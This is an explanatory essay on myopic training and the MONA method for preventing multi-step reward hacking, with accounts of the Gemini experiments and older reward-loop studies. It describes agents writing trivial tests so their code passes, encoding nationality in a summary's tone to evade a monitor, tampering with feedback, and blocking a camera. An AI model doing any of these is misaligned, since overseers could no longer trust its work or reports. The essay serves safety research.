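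Much also depended on the overseer, which Shah assumed was more capable than the agent. In iterated amplification, people use help from AI systems to oversee the next system. In debate, two systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge and one debater together can act as the overseer of the other debater. An agent trained either way could outperform any person without outperforming its overseer. Shah conceded that if the agent were more capable than its overseer, he would not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training, if at all, at teaching the agent to behave as intended in new situations. This is a large concession because the most worrying agents may be more capable than any available overseer.

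### Manipulation one paragraph at a time

Ngo argued that training with a short horizon can still reinforce slow manipulation of the supervisor, even though no early step can earn credit for a later success. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and has planned a bestseller that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor must predict how the book will continue, including the propaganda. If the propaganda persuades the supervisor, the first paragraph gets a slightly higher rating, and training reinforces the habit of planning to manipulate.

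A supervisor might foresee propaganda without imagining it in enough detail to be persuaded by it. Ngo thought such a vague forecast would be inadequate for supervising other tasks. For example, someone supervising an agent that builds a rocket has to know, months ahead, why it is making particular nuts and bolts. Ngo thought it possible but unlikely that forecasts could be detailed enough for building rockets yet too vague for propaganda to persuade the supervisor.

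The example shows that manipulation could survive a short horizon, but only if several things go wrong at once. The agent must already have made the plan, and the supervisor must reproduce the plan's persuasive force without recognizing it as manipulation. An ordinary far-sighted agent only has to try something manipulative and find that it increases its reward.

Ngo did see a difference when an agent can tamper with its feedback directly, for example by overwriting the reward signal with a high number. A far-sighted agent would learn to seek out chances to do this, while a myopic one would only take chances that came up. He doubted that this would matter in practice, because an agent was unlikely to stumble on a way to alter well-protected code, and one that did tamper would probably do so because it already wanted to.

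Later that year Uesato and colleagues, including Ngo, observed this difference in a simulated 3D world in their paper on decoupled approval. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push around. Agents that learned from reward with a long horizon tampered in 78% of episodes. Two kinds of agents that maximized approval with γ = 0 tampered in 26% and 18%. These agents grabbed the blocks when they came across them while gathering apples, but did not seek them out. An agent that could not reach its training feedback still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

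This is good evidence for the behaviour Ngo described, but it does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because the far-sighted agents received rewards while the myopic ones received approval.

### Waiting to see what happens

Delaying approval can make it easier. Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions, see the results, and then rate each action separately. The agent would still have γ = 0, and the overseer would not have to guess about the email.

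Ngo objected that this gives up the main protection. Suppose an agent takes two preparatory steps and then produces a misleading report that the overseer values at 10. The steps could earn the following credit, if the overseer sees no value in the first two when they happen:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 10 for the report, γ = 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Approval before each result, γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
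| Approval after seeing everything, γ = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, the overseer looks back, sees that the first two steps made the impressive report possible, and praises them for it. The overseer thus passes credit backwards even though the training algorithm does not, and training reinforces the whole scheme, much as it would with a long horizon. In every row, the misleading report also earns 10 by itself.

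The two had been using different definitions of myopic training. Under the first, training is myopic if the agent does not assign credit across time, so delayed approval qualifies. Under the second, training is myopic only if an action's rating does not depend on its actual effects, so delayed approval does not qualify. Ngo admitted that he had mixed up the two definitions, revised his essay, and called the delayed version "semi-myopia". He thought it was an interesting compromise that made supervision easier but left more room for manipulation. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over some number of steps should not wait that long before judging an action.

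Christiano's 2014 proposal already had this problem, because it listed the benefit of hindsight among the things that could help Hugh rate an action. If Hugh's ratings use hindsight about what Arthur did, they can bring back the incentive that a short horizon removes. Farquhar and colleagues later prohibited outcome-dependent approval in MONA for this reason, but the question of how much dependence is safe was still open when *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* took it up in 2026.

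Shah has since accepted a small amount of hindsight. In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* (2025), he considers an agent that books restaurant tables through a web browser. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. The overseer might still wrongly approve opening the menu, but could then approve going back. He expects the resulting agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

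### Short-sighted training, far-sighted agents

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily make the agent's thinking myopic. If an overseer rates the action "left" 13 and the action "right" 10 because of what happens after each, an agent can best predict those ratings by working out what happens after each action. The training therefore rewards the agent for learning to plan long-term, even though each update uses only the current rating.

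An agent may plan in order to predict a rating or because it wants the plan to succeed. Both can produce the same actions during training, so high approval does not show which one the agent has learned. Shah's claim was only about which behaviour myopic training rewards, and he did not count myopic cognition among the training's major benefits. Ngo thought that nobody had specified myopic cognition well enough to say how to train for it, and that other kinds of training might produce it just as well.

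Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, cared much more about how an agent thinks than how it is trained. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he proposed agents whose goals concern only their next action. Such an agent could think hard about distant consequences to imitate a wise, far-sighted adviser, but its only goal would be to match the adviser's answer. Hubinger argued that it would then have no reason to deceive anyone.

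Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate the adviser wouldn't acquire the adviser's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that imitation training alone would probably not produce the agent he wanted. His plan also relied on tools for inspecting a model early in training to check that it was the right kind, which he thought were probably the hardest part. Yudkowsky doubted that a myopic goal would help much, because designing something with far-reaching effects requires far-sighted reasoning somewhere in the system.

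By 2025 Shah and his colleagues were defending myopic training, but they did not promise that it would produce a myopic agent. *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* describes a remaining worry, which it credits to discussions such as Ngo's essay. In the middle of a task, an agent might think about its own goals, which may differ from its training reward, and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. MONA's training would not reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might do it anyway.

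## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

MONA leaves that possibility open because it changes only what an agent gets credit for during training. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the kind of strategy that worried them with a move AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. Top Go players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In most real tasks, though, the reward only roughly measures what people want. A baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

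Developers usually deal with reward hacks by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward to stop reinforcing it. That fails if nobody notices the behaviour. MONA is meant to stop the agent from learning reward hacks, even ones that nobody would notice.

### From the ordinary objective to MONA

Suppose an agent is in state s and takes action a. Three kinds of training give the action these scores:

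ordinary score = r(s, a) + γ × (the next reward) + γ² × (the reward after that) + …

myopic score = r(s, a)

MONA score = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

In each case, training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected score. In the MONA score, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

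In the earlier choice between left (4 now and 10 later) and right (10 now), with γ at 0.9, the scores are:

| Training | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 | left |
| Myopic, no approval | 4 | 10 | right |
| MONA, overseer foresees the later reward | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 + 0 = 10 | left |
| MONA, overseer does not foresee it | 4 + 0 = 4 | 10 + 0 = 10 | right |

Without the forecast, the agent goes right. That is good if the later 10 would have come from a fooled sensor, but bad if it would have come from a brilliant idea.

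Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the value of acting optimally from the next step on. They also prove that if the approval instead equals the value of letting an imperfect expert take over from the next step, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it picks the best action at each step on the assumption that the expert will do the rest. It can therefore do better than a program that only imitates the expert. Both proofs assume that the overseer's approval values are exactly right.

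MONA needs little new software. After an episode, the program splits the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update.

In both MONA and process supervision, an evaluator rewards each step of the agent's work. Unlike MONA, process supervision uses ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits earlier steps for later rewards. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues treat the kind of feedback and whether earlier steps get credit for later rewards as largely separate choices. Their main experiments change only the second.

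The idea reached the MONA team mainly through Christiano's writing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) had already described training a model to maximize the approval of an overseer assisted by the model itself, and named the neural-network versions of TAMER and COACH as possible ways to do it. The MONA paper calls the research on COACH and Knox's work complementary to its own, and cites Knox for the finding that human feedback can act as an advantage.

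### What the agent gains from influencing

Farquhar and colleagues' main theorem concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could raise its score by controlling that quantity directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the quantity, to something that counts towards its score.

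An action affects the next state and, through it, later states until the end of the task. Ordinary training counts the rewards from all these states, so the agent has an incentive to influence all of them. MONA scores the action only on its immediate reward and approval, so the agent gains from influencing these but not from influencing later rewards or approval.

The agent can therefore still gain by making its current action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but acknowledge that this makes single-step hacks more likely, presumably because a misleading explanation could raise the rating.

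The theorem also assumes that the overseer rates each action without waiting to see what happens. Delayed approval would add a causal path from the action to the approval through later events.

### Writing tests and then passing them

The first experiment gives a language model partial control over its own evaluation. The agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a short programming problem. It writes ten tests for a solution in the first step and the solution itself in the second.

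A copy of Gemini that does not change during training rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's reward is mainly the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passes, with a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

The following illustrative numbers leave out the penalties and count later rewards in full. Suppose the agent's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set:

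| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the code | 0.6 | 1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives them no advantage.

The team ran each method ten times on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. The ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but wrote code that did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the agents had not written.

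The ordinary agent's tests became narrower before its cheating was obvious. When the task was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole phrases. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a "solution" that returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

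Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about the value of approval. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. The team thinks this subtly affected what the agent tried and learned. The approval also contained little foresight, because it ignored coverage and, as the table shows, gave the MONA agent no more credit for thorough tests than for trivial ones. The agent's more varied tests probably came from habits Gemini already had, which the training did not change.

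### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The second experiment tests whether an agent will hide its reasoning from a monitor. The agent reads an invented application for a $5,000 loan, summarizes it, and then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the summary. A frozen Gemini model monitors the summary and deducts up to 1 point for references to nationality, including indirect hints. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

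The team rigged the labels so that the right answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the label only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that uses nationality can reach 1. In this invented setting, the intended result is the fairer score of 0.4.

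Over five runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned nearly perfect scores, while the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing wrong with either. The team then switched the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the label. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not, so only the ordinary agents were basing decisions on nationality.

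The ordinary agents passed the information on through the tone of their summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English.

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the agent did not learn this code to escape the monitor. The team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the results were much the same. Gemini probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so slanting the summary was easier to learn than naming the applicant's country.

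The accident also suggests that the monitor's approval did little to make MONA work here. The summary was protected because it received no credit for the loan decision.

The team also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini model and letting it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well with the summaries as the agent itself, so the agent was slanting them in a way that an untrained reader would pick up. By the end, about half of the agent's score depended on making the decision itself, because it had learned both to write a code in the summaries and to read it.

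*Do models say what they learn?* reports a similar bias in a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers labelled every Canadian applicant "approve" and every American one "reject", then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning. It learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but never gave nationality as a reason, even though no monitor was checking its reasoning. It described the same $1,090 shortfall as minor for a Canadian and a serious risk for an American.

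This supports the finding that ordinary training can teach hidden bias, but it did not test MONA. MONA might not have helped, because the Qwen model wrote its reasoning and decision in one response. If that response counts as a single step, MONA and ordinary training give it the same credit for the outcome. MONA helped in the Gemini experiment because the team had put the summary and the decision in separate steps.

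### What the two-step experiments add to the older evidence

Both Gemini experiments resemble Knox and Stone's Mountain Car test, because the researchers kept the feedback the same and changed only the horizon. They improve on the maze studies because nothing in Gemini's design prevented it from planning ahead, whereas the maze robots had a built-in short horizon. The MONA agents sometimes tried the multi-step hacks, but training did not reinforce them.

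The team also measured success with separate programming tests and switched nationalities, neither of which played a part in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that bad behaviour that disappears during training against a judge may only have become invisible to the judge. It recommends checking an agent with different techniques from those used to train it, as both of these tests do.

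However, the experiments involved no live human trainers, so they add no evidence that people look ahead when giving feedback. The multi-step strategies in the experiments were also the shortest possible.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer strategies in a much simpler world. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid containing two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 on every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should push in one box and stop. But the agent can block the camera's line of sight with a box, then push both boxes into the hole unseen.

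For example, if pushing in one box takes 6 steps, the return is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 20 steps, the return is 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The hack's return is almost twice as high, but only for an agent whose horizon is long enough to include the second box.

A program supplied the approval. It found the best policy for the intended task, in which the first box earns 1 and each further box loses 1, and calculated the value of every state under that policy. The team used these values as the approval, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent planned by value iteration, as VI-TAMER did, with horizons from 1 step to the full 50.

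With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, it increasingly learned to block the camera, even though the approval stayed the same. As with the agents caught in positive circuits, learning to collect more reward made it worse at the intended task.

With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be worse for safety than none.

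The team also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* recalculated the rates from the team's released data before trying learned approval. It reports that ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA training in none. MONA agents did the intended task in 99.9% of cases.

MONA can remove a hack that an agent already knows, at least in a world this small. When the team started MONA training with an agent that hacked every time, the agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is evidence against the explanation that MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never discover it.

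The approval in this experiment was unusually good because it came from a complete solution to the intended task. The noise usefully tested less accurate approval, but it was random from one state to the next. A human overseer's mistakes would probably follow a pattern, such as overrating every action that looks busy, which an agent could learn to exploit more easily than random noise.

### When a frozen model supplies the approval

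Forecasts take effort, so developers have a reason to look for an automatic substitute. In the loan task, the team tried one that seemed sensible. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to decide on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still had a horizon of one step and got no credit for its own later decision.

The hack returned when the agent learned to express nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions depended on that tone. The team switched the applicants' nationalities and found that nationality was again affecting the agent's decisions.

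The frozen model reacted to a gloomy summary as most readers would, and the agent learned to use that reaction even though the model had not learned to cooperate with it. Limiting the agent's horizon to one step did not prevent this, because the approval gave the summary credit for the later decision. Ngo and Shah had identified this problem with delayed approval, and here it occurred in a trained language model.

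A short horizon, on which much of the argument from precedent rests, was not enough by itself.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues compare six sources of approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The later sources depend more on actual outcomes, so they tend to produce higher scores but also more opportunities for hacking.

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them do so. This is one of the safest methods, but the agent cannot earn approval for a plan that the overseer would be unable to carry out.

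2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. People can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced, so the agent has more freedom. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases, and used approval of this kind in its main experiments.

3. The overseer asks a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was going to succeed.

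4. The overseer finishes the task, either in a simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the resulting score. This blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. But the agent may be able to nudge the overseer into completing one by accident, as it did with the frozen model.

5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result. If the simulator is perfect, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator blocks only the hacks that depend on something it leaves out.

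6. The overseer lets the agent finish the task in reality, then calculates the approval from the rewards just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Nothing of MONA's protection remains.

The older experiments would fall at different points on this scale. Praising a Tetris placement on sight is close to the second method. The +4 that the TurtleBot's trainer gave at the end of lure training was closer to the sixth. Success with one kind of feedback is therefore weak evidence that the other is safe, even though a person pressed a button in both cases.

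Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find out, in a realistic setting, which method gives the best balance of safety and creativity.

### Longer horizons and larger steps

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In this version of MONA, an action gets credit for the immediate rewards over the next M steps, plus the overseer's approval of the position the agent has reached by then:

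score = (immediate rewards over the next M steps) + (approval of what follows)

A horizon of M steps sets a sharper boundary than a discount factor. It can count nearby rewards in full, and it gives no direct credit for anything more than M steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its value, and one twenty steps away for about 12%.

Later rewards can still influence an action indirectly. Suppose M is 2, so the agent's first action gets credit for the reward on the second step. The agent's behaviour on the second step was shaped by training that counts the third step's reward, so the credit the first action gets depends partly on rewards outside its own horizon. The team expects this effect to be more benign than direct long-range optimization, but finds it hard to predict.

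A longer horizon does not always lead to higher reward, either. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent with a one-step horizon happens to take the best path and gets a total of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon chooses a path that looks better over two steps and ends up with −91. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can stumble into a long reward hack if the first part of the hack happens to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but because they can happen, there is no simple proof that MONA rules out hacks of a given length.

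The safe horizon also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of Camera Dropbox with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In a real task, developers would not know how complicated the easiest hack was, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The size of a step matters for the same reason. A step might be a single web request, a turn in a conversation or an entire report, and all the actions within it can be credited together. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within one. They acknowledge that this could be a severe restriction for an agent far more capable than people.

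### What MONA costs

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacks. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This would have been the best strategy in the final experiment if the long code it required had not lost points for length. A chatbot that flatters its user within a single reply is another example of a single-step hack. The team argues that such hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful than multi-step ones, but this is a practical judgment that the experiments did not test.

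MONA also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn this way. A MONA agent could still be superhuman in other respects, such as working much faster than people or explaining a new idea well enough for the overseer to approve it. But it will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, so MONA makes sense only for developers who distrust the measured reward.

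The team recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of January 2025, but expected monitoring to become less reliable as agents improved. In one of their examples, an agent with the task of making money using a computer discovers that it can email ransomware. A scanner would probably catch the malicious code. But if developers used the scanner's result as a reward in ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it.

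They did allow for exceptions, such as a safety property so important that developers could not accept even rare, disguised failures. Based on the loan experiment, they also warned that, with the systems of the time, developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward should not use a full horizon unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

Part of the reason for waiting now looks weaker. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues said there was little serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind. By April 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) was describing it as a systemic weakness of current training methods, with examples including agents that rewrite tests and tamper with tools or logs. The paper does not establish how many of these hacks needed several steps, which is what matters for MONA.

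### Objections to the experiments

Readers of the team's post pointed out that the team had designed its tasks to make reward hacking possible. They asked for results on ordinary tasks, where it would be easier to judge how much MONA reduces performance. The team agreed. It had tried more realistic settings, but at the time it struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models.

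Ordinary training does not always find the hack, even in a task built to contain one. In an experiment the team left out of its main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes using the size of an opening bid as a secret signal, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits. MONA agents did the same, so the experiment could not show any benefit from MONA.

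Another reader asked whether MONA was better than letting the overseer choose the actions. If an AI overseer can tell which action is best, it may be able to do the task itself, without a second agent. Training the MONA agent would then be worthwhile only if it came up with useful actions the overseer would not have thought of.

The team replied that MONA had improved its agents' true performance in both language-model tasks. The agent and the overseer were versions of the same model, so the agent's score before training roughly showed what the overseer could do alone. This answer is reasonable for the loan task but, as the team admitted, weaker for the programming task, because they had told the agent, but not the overseer, to program badly. They did not directly compare the trained agents with the overseer working alone.

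The core team has since moved on to other projects. They expected multi-step training of language models to have become easier and hoped others would try MONA on more realistic tasks.

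## Reward loops and multi-step reward hacks compared

No one has yet tried MONA on realistic tasks, so part of the case for short horizons rests on the older experiments with live trainers. Those experiments are relevant only if the reward loops that TAMER avoided are the same kind of failure as the multi-step reward hacks that MONA is designed to prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy with a high return, in which at least two steps are necessary together but insufficient separately. A positive circuit usually fits this definition. When a virtual dog cut back through the garden, it was blamed for those steps, and they increased its return only because it could then collect praise for the path again. Pushing a box in front of the camera carries a penalty of 0.01 and increases the return only when the second box goes into the hole. The feedback on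 each step can look reasonable by itself, but an agent that maximizes the total finds a strategy nobody wanted.

A circuit can also consist of a single repeated action, such as standing still. If standing still earns 0.5 and walking to the goal earns 1, an agent with γ = 0 walks. But if the trainer praises standing still more than any other action, the agent stands still at any γ, so a short horizon does not prevent this single-step hack.

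### The same pattern in two experiments

Knox and Stone varied the discount factor γ in Mountain Car, and Farquhar's team varied how many steps of reward counted in Camera Dropbox, but neither changed the feedback.

| | Mountain Car | Camera Dropbox |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the feedback | Key presses by 19 people | A program |
| What the experimenters varied | γ, from 0 to 1 | The horizon, from 1 to 50 steps |
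| Short horizon | The car reaches the top | The agent pushes in one box, if the approval is accurate |
| Long horizon | The car repeats a circuit and never reaches the top | The agent blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes |
| Measured reward | Higher with the long horizon | Higher with the long horizon |

In Mountain Car, more praise was closely associated with worse driving. Knox and Stone found that, for 16 of the 19 trainers, every γ that led to the worst possible performance also led to more predicted praise than any γ that led to better performance. Results for the other three trainers deviated from this pattern by 15% or less.

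The two experiments went wrong for different reasons, however. The Mountain Car trainers judged actions well enough for an agent with γ = 0 to learn from their feedback, and their praise became misleading only when the software added it up. In Camera Dropbox, the reward itself was wrong, because the agent received 1 for a second box when it should have received −1.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

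Reward loops predate TAMER. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, presumably because it was rewarded for part of each circle and not penalised for the rest.

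Adding rewards to guide an agent like this is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 100. If the programmer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, riding forward and then back earns:

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1

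With γ = 1, the agent can repeat this forever and collect more reward than the goal gives. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because the two moves then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, as they would without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The programmer gives each state s a number called its potential, Φ(s), which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is:

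bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward never changes which policy is best. Such a bonus equals the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, where the potential can be any function of the state. With any other form of bonus, the policy that earns the most reward can be suboptimal for the original task, unless the programmer knows enough about the task to rule this out.

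A loop through three states, A, B and C, shows why. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for moving from A to B, 1 for moving from B to C, and −1 for returning from C to A. The table compares these rewards with bonuses computed from potentials of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

| Step | Raw praise | Potential bonus, γ = 1 | Potential bonus, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0.9 − 0 = +0.9 |
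| B to C | +1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | 1.8 − 1 = +0.8 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Return from one lap | +1 with γ = 1 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0 |

The potential bonuses cancel because going back subtracts everything the agent gained by going forward, but the raw praise adds another point every lap. The trainer could have fixed this by pressing the blame key twice, since Knox and Stone told their maze trainers that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. But a trainer who sees one wrong move has no obvious reason to work out how much earlier praise the blame should cancel.

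The proof of the theorem follows the same accounting. Klassen shows that the bonuses change each action's value under the best policy in the same way:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. COACH can use an advantage in place of an action value for much the same reason. The bonuses can still help by making the best action easier to find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates are based on the potentials.

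### When forward-looking feedback is safe to add up

A long horizon is safe with forward-looking feedback if the feedback measures changes in the agent's prospects, subtracting credit when progress is lost, and if the task's own reward is right. Exact optimal advantages meet the first condition. Knox and colleagues show that these advantages equal the task's reward plus a potential-based bonus, where each state's potential is its best possible value. This is why the exact advantages in their analysis gave the same best policy at every γ.

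The theorem also explains why restarting the maze helped. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a trainer adds 0.5 to every reward out of general kindness. In a task that never ends, this is a potential bonus in which every state has a potential of −50:

0.99 × (−50) − (−50) = 0.5

The trainer's bonus therefore cannot change the best policy. But if the task ends at the goal, no further reward follows, so the potential there has to be 0. The bonus for the last move would then have to be 50, and the trainer adds only 0.5. Restarting the task makes up the difference. Knox and Stone note that restarting is equivalent to giving the agent, when it reaches the goal, the reward it can expect from starting again.

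MONA needs similar care if its horizon is longer than one step. Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of reward shaping, and they describe two ways of adding it. Their general formula adds approval once, at the end of the horizon, while their account of the Camera Dropbox software adds it to the reward at every step. The two are equivalent with a one-step horizon but can differ greatly over 50 steps. If the approval is the value of a position, say 0.94, an agent that gets it at every step can earn about 0.93 per step by waiting, so the overseer would have created a positive circuit. Approving only the improvement in value avoids this. The published agents blocked the camera instead of waiting, so such a loop does not seem to explain the hacking.

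### Why this does not fix a wrong reward

A potential bonus leaves the best policy under the original reward unchanged, even if that policy is a hack. In the earlier Camera Dropbox illustration, pushing in one box took 6 steps and returned 0.94, while the hack took 20 steps and returned 1.80. Suppose the overseer adds a bonus equal to the improvement in value under the intended task, the agent starts in a state worth 0.94, and the first step of the hack leaves it one step further from completing the task as intended.

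| | Intended behaviour | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over the whole task | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| The same, plus improvements in value | 0 | 0.86 |
| First step only, plus its improvement | −0.01 + 0.01 = 0 | −0.01 − 0.01 = −0.02 |

Over the whole task, the approvals lower both returns by 0.94, so the hack's return is still 0.86 higher. If only the first step counts, the intended behaviour has the higher return, because the later reward for the second box is excluded and the approval determines the ranking.

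This also shows that MONA does not follow the theorem's rule. If γ is 0, the potential bonus is −Φ(s) for every action, so it carries no information about the future and cannot affect the agent's choice. MONA deliberately bases approval on an action's expected future consequences, while training the agent without regard to later rewards. Approval can therefore lead the agent to choose a different action than the reward alone would, which a potential bonus could never do.

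The choice of horizon is thus partly a choice between two kinds of error. With potential bonuses and a full horizon, a bad forecast can slow the agent down, but a flaw in the reward can change what it ends up doing. With a one-step horizon, flaws in later rewards do not matter, but a bad forecast can make the agent choose the wrong action. A designer should prefer the long horizon if they trust the reward more than the overseer's foresight, and the short one otherwise.

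### Noticing and correcting the failure

A person can see a robot walking in circles, but a multi-step hack may be harder to see because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, early steps can make evaluations of later steps unreliable. The narrow tests made bad code look good, and the blocked camera never recorded the first box. The agent may also reach situations that people have never had to judge.

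How hard a failure is to detect depends partly on the overseer. Anyone who read the programming agent's ten identical tests would have noticed the problem, but the model that graded them had no instruction to check for repetition. The slanted loan summaries were harder to detect because each one looked like ordinary caution or optimism.

Farquhar and colleagues say that to correct bad behaviour after it appears, developers must notice it, find a change that stops it without ruining the agent, be able to replace the agent, and do all this before the behaviour causes serious harm. The maze robot was about as easy a case as possible. Its trainers could see what it was doing, they had a key for blame, and its failure to find the water harmed nobody. Yet most of their reward models still contained a positive circuit at the end. Noticing a loop is therefore not always enough to remove it, which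 makes the prospects for correcting hidden hacks look worse.

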